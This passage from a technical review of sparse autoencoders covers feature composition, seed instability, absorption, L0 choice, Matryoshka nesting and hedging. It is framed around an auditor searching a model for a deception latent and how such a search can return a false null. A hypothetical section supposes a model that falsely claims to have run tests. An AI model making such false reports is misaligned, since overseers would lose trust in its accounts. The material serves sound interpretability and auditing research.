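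Their shortcut probably misclassifies some of these compositions. In the example above, the blue-square direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both blue and square, just over the 0.7 threshold. An equal mixture of three features at right angles to each other has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so the shortcut would label it novel even if the narrower dictionary had all three. Some of the 657 novel latents may therefore be combinations of features the narrower dictionary already had.

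Each dictionary is trained separately, so a wider one does not simply add entries to a narrower one. Searching the 98,304-latent dictionary therefore does not cover the 49,152-latent one or the other narrower ones.

### Taking Einstein apart

To see how common composition is, Leask and colleagues trained a smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE's dictionary. These directions are vectors in the same space as the activations, so the meta-SAE can learn to rebuild each one from a few shared parts, called meta-latents. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, and it learned 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction.

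One latent in the original dictionary responds to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents correspond to scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another is not in the shared parts. To test whether the parts make sense to a reader, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents and would usually be about something unrelated. The descriptions of the meta-latents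 also drew on the descriptions of the latents they were active for, so they may have given away a little of the answer.

The meta-latents look like the latents of a narrow dictionary, which matters more for a search across widths. Many of them had a close match in the 3,072-latent dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained directly on GPT-2. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar directions from an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. The wide dictionary had therefore kept much of the narrow one's content as components of more specific latents.

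An auditor looking for "German" might therefore find no latent for it in a wide dictionary, even though it is one component of the Einstein latent and perhaps of many others. Searching text labels would probably miss it too, since the Einstein latent's label is likely to be about Einstein. She could train a meta-SAE and search its meta-latents, but she would have to choose a width for that dictionary as well.

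In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to prevent composition during training. He trained the main SAE and the meta-SAE together, and penalised the main SAE for every direction that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, an ordinary SAE with 20,480 latents had one latent for "let" in suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. The penalised SAE of the same width had a separate latent for each use.

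On average the gains were small. A score for how accurately written descriptions fit the latents, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and 51.6% of matched latents improved. The latents' tendency to activate together fell by 7.5%, but four other ordinary SAEs were already about 5% below Levinson's baseline, so the choice of baseline may account for much of the drop. He describes his results on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, as directional only, because the SAEs had not finished training. The "let" example still suggests that changing the training objective can separate cases that an ordinary SAE of the same width merges.

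### Two runs at the same width

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, keeping the width, the data and the order of the data the same. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one component of Pythia-160M, another small open model, and paired the latents to make the total similarity as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. 42% of latents passed. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

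Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, often in other languages. An auditor looking for a concept that specific could get a match or a null result depending on the random seed.

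As more runs are added, the share of a run's latents with no counterpart in any other run falls slowly. With nine seeds, it was still about 35%. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits this decline much better than one that falls to zero.

These figures seem to conflict with those of Leask and colleagues, who found that 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same width. The main reason is probably that Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly studied TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents on each token. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAE designs on GPT-2, those with a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds.

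In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) followed this up on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted how often each latent in one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% to 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. In SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, less than 1% of latents were in the second group. These SAEs also reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity.

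The split matters for deciding how many runs to search. If a latent has probability $p$ of appearing in any one run, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Three runs would miss the latent less than 2% of the time if $p = 0.75$, but 86% of the time if $p = 0.05$. In the second case, the auditor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She can't tell in advance which case applies to her target. Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't estimate $p$ for features that no run found, so their figures leave those features out.

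Many of the unstable latents respond to bits of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable latents more often respond to phrases and meanings. Switching off large numbers of unstable latents barely changed GPT-2's predictions. This is somewhat reassuring, because a deception latent would presumably respond to meaning and so be more likely to be stable. But even the unstable latents were active on about one token in 550 on average, so this is weak evidence about a concept that comes up once in a million tokens.

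Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same region of the activation space, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the plane reliably, but each run divided it along different directions. If the auditor's target lies in such a region, a run with no matching latent may still have captured the information but happened to divide the region along other directions.

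How stability changes with width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds as dictionaries got wider. Gerasimov and colleagues tried three widths and got mixed results. Between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The amount of training data matters too. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 29% of the latents trained on 50 million tokens closely matched those of a reference trained on 500 million, compared with only 2% of those trained on 5 million.

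A width sweep with one run per width, like the one on GPT-2, can't separate these effects. If a latent appears at 1,536 and not at 768, the extra width may have exposed it, or a second run at 768 might have found it anyway. The 94% match rate suggests that chance explains only a small part of the 657 novel latents, but the same sweep with TopK SAEs would be much harder to interpret. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every Gemma Scope SAE with the same seed, so comparing those SAEs can't separate the effects in Gemma models either.

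### More runs or more width

An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between several runs at one width and a single wider dictionary. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) compared eight pooled SAEs with one SAE that had as many latents as the eight combined, looking for the single latent that best detected a known concept in Pythia-70M. The pooled SAEs reached 63% accuracy on review sentiment and 72% on programming languages, compared with 60% and 68% for the wide SAE. There was almost no difference on news topics or document language. Most of these gaps are within the margin of error, so pooling seems to be about as good as widening for common concepts, but the study did not search for rare ones.

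Pooling made the search more repeatable. Gadgil and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Gemma 2 2B and compared each latent with its closest match in another repetition. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.63 for the pooled runs and 0.27 for the single wide SAE.

They also trained the eight SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones. The sequence explained 99.5% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, compared with 94.8% for the wide SAE, and its later SAEs tended to learn more specific latents. This could help a null search, since the reconstruction error is one place a missed feature could be. But the later latents may be too narrow to match a general concept. With only one latent allowed per concept, the sequence did worse than ordinary pooling on three of the four tasks.

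### Choosing a width

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and use the one that suits the task. Their own tests support this advice. They measured how well the best single latent at each width predicted the labels in eight datasets, and the relationship between width and accuracy was complicated and differed between datasets. They also switched off the latents for one category and checked whether this affected other categories. Wider dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not with every increase in width.

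The advice is hard to apply when a search finds nothing. Someone detecting sentiment in reviews can score each width against labelled reviews and keep the best, but an auditor who has found no deception latent at any width has nothing to score. She could choose the width that works best for related concepts she knows the model has, but the eight datasets give little reason to expect that the best width for one concept is the best for another.

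Leask and colleagues studied only two models, and their widest dictionary, with 98,304 latents, has less than a hundredth as many alive latents as the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. They conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a complete list of indivisible features, but they don't claim to have shown that such a list is impossible.

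## First-letter features: concepts that wider dictionaries lose

Absorption can hide a concept even when the dictionary has a latent for it, because that latent appears to represent the concept but fails to activate on inputs where a more specific latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and studied it with a simple concept, the first letter of a word, where it is easy to check whether a latent for "starts with S" activates on every word that starts with S.

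### The spelling task

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The model is good at this task. They recorded its activations on the word to be spelled and trained a probe for each letter, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They treated the probes as ground truth. If the S probe classifies a word as starting with S, the activations contain that information, so a reliable S latent should activate on the word too.

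They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which come in a range of L0 values. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. Each letter usually had only one or two plausible candidates. In every SAE, the chosen latents classified words less well than the probes did.

For example, in one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. But it did not activate on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT", activated instead.

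Latent 1085 carried the missing letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the S direction. Switching it off hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from latent 1085 before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant.

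Ordinary feature splitting is easier to deal with. In one SAE for the first layer, the letter L had two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Someone looking for "starts with L" could find both and use them together. But someone who finds latent 6510 has no obvious reason to suspect that it misses "short".

### Why training favours absorption

A small example shows why an SAE learns this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for the parent feature, "starts with S", and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for the child feature, the word "short". Suppose the directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1 when present. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activations are $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ on "short" and $\mathbf{p}$ on other words that start with S. Two latents can represent this in two ways:

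| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S latent | $\mathbf{p}$ | $\mathbf{p}$ |
| Direction of the "short" latent | $\mathbf{c}$ | $(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both reconstruct every word perfectly. Absorption uses one active latent on "short" where the separate latents use two, for the same saving as with the blue square. The S latent's encoder only has to subtract the child's direction:

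$$f_S(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left((\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot \mathbf{x}\right)$$

This gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". Unlike the general latents for blue and square, the S latent stays in the dictionary, but with a hole in it. Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss keeps falling as absorption goes from none to complete. (Their proof lets the child's direction grow longer than one, which makes the saving a full $\lambda$.)

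They also trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents did not cause the absorption. TopK SAEs also absorb features, because absorption lets another latent be active, which improves the reconstruction.

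Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent still activated on child examples, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption can also happen when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. In a test where this happened 5% of the time, the parent's latent dropped to 0.67 when both were present. An auditor who sets a minimum activation for a match could miss either case.

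### Measuring absorption across widths

To count cases in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first identified each letter's main latents, allowing for ordinary splits such as the one for L. They counted a word as absorbed if it met all of these conditions:

- the probe recognised the letter, but none of the letter's main latents activated;
- of all the latents, switching off one particular other latent did the most damage to the spelling, by a clear margin;
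- that latent's direction had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe correctly classified as starting with the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0.

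The mechanism suggests why absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider. A narrow dictionary may have no latent for "short", so no such latent can fire in place of the S latent on that word. A wider dictionary has latents for more and rarer words, and each could replace the first-letter latent on its own word.

The measured rates are probably too low, because they leave out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so switching off latents on the original word has little effect.

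Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, changed the measure to cover these cases. They dropped the switching-off step and calculated how much each latent contributes in the direction of the letter's probe. If $M$ is the contribution of the main latents and $A$ that of the absorbing ones, a word's score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

In the partial example above, the parent's latent supplies 0.22 of the parent direction and the child's latent about 0.78, so the score would be 0.78. The original measure would have counted no absorption. The new measure may overcount absorption, because the published settings count any other active latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction.

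Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, absorption got worse with width for every design, though only slightly for nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries. It also got worse with width in Gemma Scope, where they tested dictionaries of up to about a million latents on two models. The SAEs they trained themselves all saw the same amount of data, so the wider ones may have been less fully trained, which could explain some of the trend.

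Wider SAEs preserved more of the model's ability to predict text, and a language model could describe their latents more accurately. An auditor who chose a dictionary by those two measures would tend to pick the widest, which for standard designs also has the most absorption.

### A hypothetical deception audit

Suppose a model has a general feature for deceptive statements and a narrower one for false claims to have run a test. (This example is hypothetical; both groups of researchers measured absorption only for first letters.) A medium-sized dictionary has a "deceptive statement" latent that activates on all kinds of deception. A wider dictionary also has a latent for false claims to have run a test, which has absorbed the general feature in those cases.

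An auditor worried about false test claims runs examples of them through the wider dictionary, and the "deceptive statement" latent stays off. If she treats that latent as a deception detector, she will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent these claims as deceptive.

The narrower latent would be active, but she might not recognise it. She could easily label it "reports of test results", just as a reader of latent 1085's examples would probably say it was about the word "short" and not mention the letter S. If enough other latents have each absorbed a kind of deception, the general latent may miss so many examples that it fails her match criterion too. A search of the widest dictionary alone would then return a false null, even though the medium-sized dictionary had a latent that would have passed.

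If she has labelled examples, she could train a deception probe and look for latents that point partly in its direction. She would need a low threshold for cosine similarity, because the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found typically had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe, far below the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues used to match latents in GPT-2.

It is unclear how common this would be for deception. First letters may be an extreme case because every word has one, so each letter has thousands of possible children, many of them common enough to have their own latents. Deception probably has fewer such subtypes, and many of them are rare. An auditor therefore can't use the measured rates to estimate how often a deception latent would fail, but the rates are another reason to keep narrower dictionaries in the search. Narrower dictionaries won't solve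 the problem completely, partly because very narrow ones are prone to hedging, where one latent mixes correlated features.

### The wrong L0

An auditor could reduce absorption by searching dictionaries with a high L0, but Chanin and colleagues found that this makes individual latents less precise. At a low L0, the letter latents rarely activated on the wrong words but missed many right ones. At a high L0, the reverse was true. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so a setting tuned on common concepts may not suit a rare target.

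An L0 that is too high or too low can also distort latents when no feature is the parent of another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents at different L0 values. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, it recovered many features but mixed others together. At 5, every latent was distorted.

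The low-L0 SAE was wrong because training rewards mixing features. Suppose two features, each of strength 1, often occur together, but only one latent may be active. When both occur, a latent for only the first feature misses the second, which leaves a squared error of 1. A latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the pair perfectly but leaves a squared error of 0.5 when the first feature occurs alone. If the features occur together often enough, the mixed latent has the lower average error.

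Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in a simple case with two features, some mixing of the two lowers the reconstruction error if they ever occur together. In their data with 50 features, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an average error of 2.73. A dictionary containing exactly the right features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so an auditor choosing between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

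Features that tend not to occur together also cause trouble, because a latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of Harry Potter. The latent closest to an auditor's target could be so contaminated that it fails her match criterion.

They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values, and used small groups of latents to detect more than 100 known concepts. Detection was best at an L0 of about 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, as do the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, though the best L0 for GPT-2 may differ. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks. These recommendations differ partly because they come from different tests. The best L0 for detecting one letter with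 a single latent may not be the best for detecting a broader concept with a group of latents.

An auditor with no labelled examples of her target can't run a detection test, but she can measure how similar the latents' directions are. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions will overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of latents was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap barely changed across a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low.

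A real model may have no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that 750 was too low for some features and too high for others.

Sparsity can even determine whether the general or the specific concept survives. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which child features such as apple and banana disappear into a single latent for fruit. Suppose each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, two fruits are present, and leaving out what is distinctive about a fruit adds an error of $\alpha^2$. Two fruit-specific latents add $2\lambda$, while the general one adds $\lambda + 2\alpha^2$, so the general latent alone gives a lower loss when $\lambda > 2\alpha^2$. Simulated data fitted the general version of this formula well, but the evidence from a real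 model, Pythia-160M, is more indirect. If the formula holds there too, an auditor looking for a specific concept could miss it at a high $\lambda$ and find it at a lower one, at the same width.

A search therefore has to cover L0 as well as width, and the two can't be tuned separately. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. A width sweep that holds L0 constant may suit its narrow dictionaries better than its wide ones, so some apparent effects of width could be effects of L0. Covering both multiplies the number of dictionaries to train. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values at each of three widths, or 18 dictionaries for a single SAE design at one layer, before any repeats with different seeds.

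## Matryoshka dictionaries: many widths trained as one

An auditor who wants both general and specific latents has to search narrow dictionaries as well as wide ones, because a wide dictionary may have split or absorbed the general latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to get both from a single dictionary in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside a large one, and each smaller dictionary has to work without the rest. They offer it as an alternative to training and testing a sweep of sizes, which they call costly. Google DeepMind has since used the method in its Gemma Scope 2 collection. If nesting can replace a sweep, an auditor could search one dictionary and claim that no latent at any of its widths matches her target.

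### The nested loss

The main dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained has 65,536 latents in five levels. The first level consists of the first 2,048 latents, the second of the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full dictionary. For each token the encoder computes the activations once, and the decoder then makes five reconstructions, one from each level. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

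$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2$$

$M$ is the list of level sizes. The formula omits a small extra term that discourages dead latents. The first latent contributes to all five reconstructions, while the last contributes only to the fifth. Early latents therefore reduce the loss most by representing common, general features, and later ones can add detail.

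The level sizes can be fixed, as here, or drawn at random for each batch of data. The two versions performed about equally on dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, but fixed sizes did slightly better on some tests, so Bussmann and colleagues used them for the large dictionary.

The Matryoshka dictionaries used BatchTopK to control L0, the number of latents active on a token. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average L0 but lets individual tokens use more or fewer latents.

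### Why absorption stops paying

The "starts with S" example from the previous section shows how nesting changes the incentive. Suppose the inner level contains only the S latent, and the full dictionary also has a latent for the word "short". As before, the two features have strength 1 and are at right angles. If each level has its own sparsity penalty, the losses on the word "short" are:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
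|---|---|---|
| Error, inner level | 1 | 2 |
| Error, full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, inner level | $\lambda$ | 0 |
| Penalty, full dictionary | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Total | $1 + 3\lambda$ | $2 + 1.41\lambda$ |

In an ordinary SAE, the loss is computed only on the full dictionary, so absorption has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. With nesting, it has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.63. The encoder runs only once, so the S latent has the same activation in the inner level and the full dictionary. If it is inactive on "short", the inner level has nothing to reconstruct the word with.

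This protection works only if a level boundary separates the general latent from the specific one. With fixed sizes, the first 2,048 latents always appear together, so one of them can still absorb another. More levels should therefore help. In shorter training runs, absorption was worse with three levels than with five, and slightly better with ten than with five. However, the ten-level version was much worse at preserving the model's predictions, and its latents were harder to interpret.

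*C2R* (2026) proposes a rival method that penalises redundant activations directly, and criticises nested training for lacking a clear theoretical explanation. The table explains only the simplest case, with one parent and one child on opposite sides of a boundary.

### Trees and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could be present only if its parent was. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE did not activate when a child was present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE did, and each Matryoshka latent's direction closely matched one true feature. This was a favourable test because both SAEs had a latent for every feature, whereas real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than the model has features.

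Their second experiment used a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained ordinary SAEs at six widths, from 30 to 10,000 latents. The 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, which activated on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name activated instead. "Sue" also had its own latent.

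They then trained a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity. It had latents for Lily, for Sue and for female names, along with a general female-words latent that still activated on all of them. An auditor could find the general concept and the specific names in the same dictionary. A width sweep that included the 300-latent dictionary would also have found both. The researchers picked out this one example, so it can't show how common the effect is.

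### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The third experiment was much larger. Bussmann and colleagues trained five versions of their 65,536-latent dictionary, with L0 values from 20 to 320, on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared these with six other SAE designs. At an L0 of 40, the results for first letters and reconstruction were:

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
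|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than other designs but nearly eliminated the absorption of first-letter features. Feeding its reconstructions back into the language model hurt the model's predictions about as much as feeding in those from other designs, at least at higher L0 values.

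They also tested whether a single latent could detect known concepts in 35 tasks, covering professions, sentiment, programming languages, human languages and news topics. Matryoshka SAEs beat ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at every L0. On most tests, their performance stayed about the same or improved as the width rose from 4,000 to 65,000, while other designs often got worse. This makes a wide dictionary a less risky choice for an auditor.

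Matryoshka SAEs did far better than the alternatives on two tests of concept erasure. These are their largest gains, but also the least trustworthy. The first test trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman, then switches off the latents for gender and measures how well the classifier recovers the profession. The second switches off the latents for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

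However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that both scores could fall as an SAE trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. On artificial data, the gender-style test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either score. The tests for detecting concepts were more reliable, and he did not audit the absorption measure.

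Nesting did not, however, improve coverage in a test with known features. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that plays chess and measured how well the latents matched predefined features of the board. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse above it. This matters to an auditor, who mainly needs to know how many of the model's features the dictionary covers. But the chess model is small, so the result may not carry over to language models.

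*SynthSAEBench* gives a better result on artificial data. Of the five designs it compares, Matryoshka SAEs had latents that best matched the true features. The best of them reached an average F1 of about 0.88 as detectors, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on labelled examples, so the activations contained information about the features that even the best SAE did not separate out.

### One nested dictionary or five separate ones

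Nesting saves little computation. Bussmann and colleagues report that training five nested levels took about 50% longer than training the widest dictionary alone. The five level sizes add up to 118,784 latents, 1.8 times the width of the largest, so five separate dictionaries would take about 1.8 times as long to train as the widest alone if training time is proportional to width. The saving is small because the widest dictionary accounts for most of that time. Nesting saves more search effort, because the auditor has 65,536 latents to check and label instead of 118,784.

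The nested levels also differ from the dictionaries they would replace. In a separate experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with five levels, from 2,304 to 36,864 latents, and five ordinary SAEs with the same widths and matching L0 values. The ordinary SAEs explained more variance at every width. The researchers compared reconstruction and composition but did not check whether the two sets contained latents for the same concepts, which an auditor would want to know before giving up the sweep.

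Latents in the Matryoshka dictionary shared less content than those in the ordinary one. A meta-SAE, which reconstructs latents from shared parts, explained 42% of the variance in latent directions for the largest Matryoshka dictionary and 55% for the ordinary one. In a Matryoshka dictionary, concepts such as "German" may therefore be less likely to end up only as parts of other latents.

In the nested dictionary, an average of 32 latents were active per token (the L0), and about 22 of those were among the first 2,304. The other 34,560 latents, where an auditor would expect to find most of the narrow concepts, supplied about ten.

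Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to worry about those narrow concepts. In their example with two fruits, an ordinary SAE has a lower loss with one general fruit latent than with two specific ones when $\lambda > 2\alpha^2$, where $\alpha^2$ is the error from leaving out what is distinctive about a fruit. If nesting keeps the general latent active anyway, each specific latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes $\alpha^2$ of error, so it is worth activating only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. The specific concepts then disappear at half the sparsity penalty it would take in an ordinary SAE. This argument that nesting protects general concepts partly by making specific ones easier to lose requires the first latent to line up with the general feature, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data model does not guarantee this.

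Even the largest level can miss rare concepts. If the frequency law from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with 65,536 alive latents would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 65,000 tokens. A rarer concept would probably be missing from all five levels. The four inner levels would add no evidence of absence, because the full dictionary already contains their latents.

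The levels also share one layer, one dataset and one training run. Suppose an ordinary SAE has a 5% chance of learning a particular latent, depending on its random seed. If the chance is the same at every width, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five independently trained dictionaries learns it. A nested dictionary with the same 5% chance is trained only once, so its chance stays at 5%. A sweep can also use a different L0 at each width, but the levels of a Matryoshka SAE share one set of activations, so their L0 values can't be tuned separately.

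### Hedging

The inner levels have another weakness because each is effectively a narrow dictionary. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE mixes correlated features, or "hedges", when it has too few latents to represent them separately.

Their simplest example has two features and an SAE with one latent. Feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, on a fifth of those inputs, so 20% of all inputs have feature 1 alone and 5% have both. Ideally the latent would represent only feature 1.

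To see why it doesn't, let the latent's direction tilt from feature 1 towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$, and let its activation be whatever gives the best reconstruction along that direction. If the features have strength 1 and are at right angles, the average error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error the tilt causes when feature 1 is alone, and the second is the error when both features are present. With no tilt, the total error is 0.05. It is lowest, at about 0.038, when the tilt is 13 degrees and the latent contains feature 2 at roughly a quarter of the strength of feature 1. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data learned nearly the same mixture.

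A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because feature 2 appears only when the latent is already active. The result depended on how the features were related:

- If they were independent, the latent represented feature 1 cleanly.
- If they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the latent mixed them at a low sparsity penalty but not at a high one.
- If they tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative component of feature 2, whatever the penalty.

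A second latent solved the problem for the correlated features. For the parent and child, though, it replaced hedging with absorption.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If the old latents had contained pieces of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift as they lost those pieces. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the amount they would expect with 64 random directions.

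They tried widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far worse in the narrow dictionaries, especially at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. They added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an attribute web pages often use to link to stylesheets. It had apparently contained part of the more specific stylesheet concept before that concept had its own latent.

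An auditor could miss a concept that has no latent of its own but is present as a small part of several correlated latents. In a narrow dictionary, for example, latents for crime fiction, sales talk and apologies might each capture a little of "deception", but none of them would pass as a deception latent.

A wide ordinary dictionary has less hedging than a narrow one. In a Matryoshka SAE, however, the inner latents remain part of the full dictionary, and the inner losses keep pulling them towards mixtures of features. A sweep gives the auditor narrow dictionaries with more hedging and wide ones with more absorption, so a concept distorted in one might be recognisable in another. A nested dictionary offers only one compromise between hedging and absorption.

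### Balancing the levels

Hedging makes a general latent respond more strongly when a child feature is present, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to cancel one with the other by giving each level's loss its own weight, $\beta_m$. Setting every weight to one gives the usual Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

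With one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. An auditor would have to expect some of both in a real model, where children differ much more in frequency.

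Dictionaries with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, were trained on Gemma 2 2B. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. Dictionaries with a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level about a third of the weight of the largest, were better at detecting concepts and avoiding feature splitting than those at either extreme, and their absorption stayed low.

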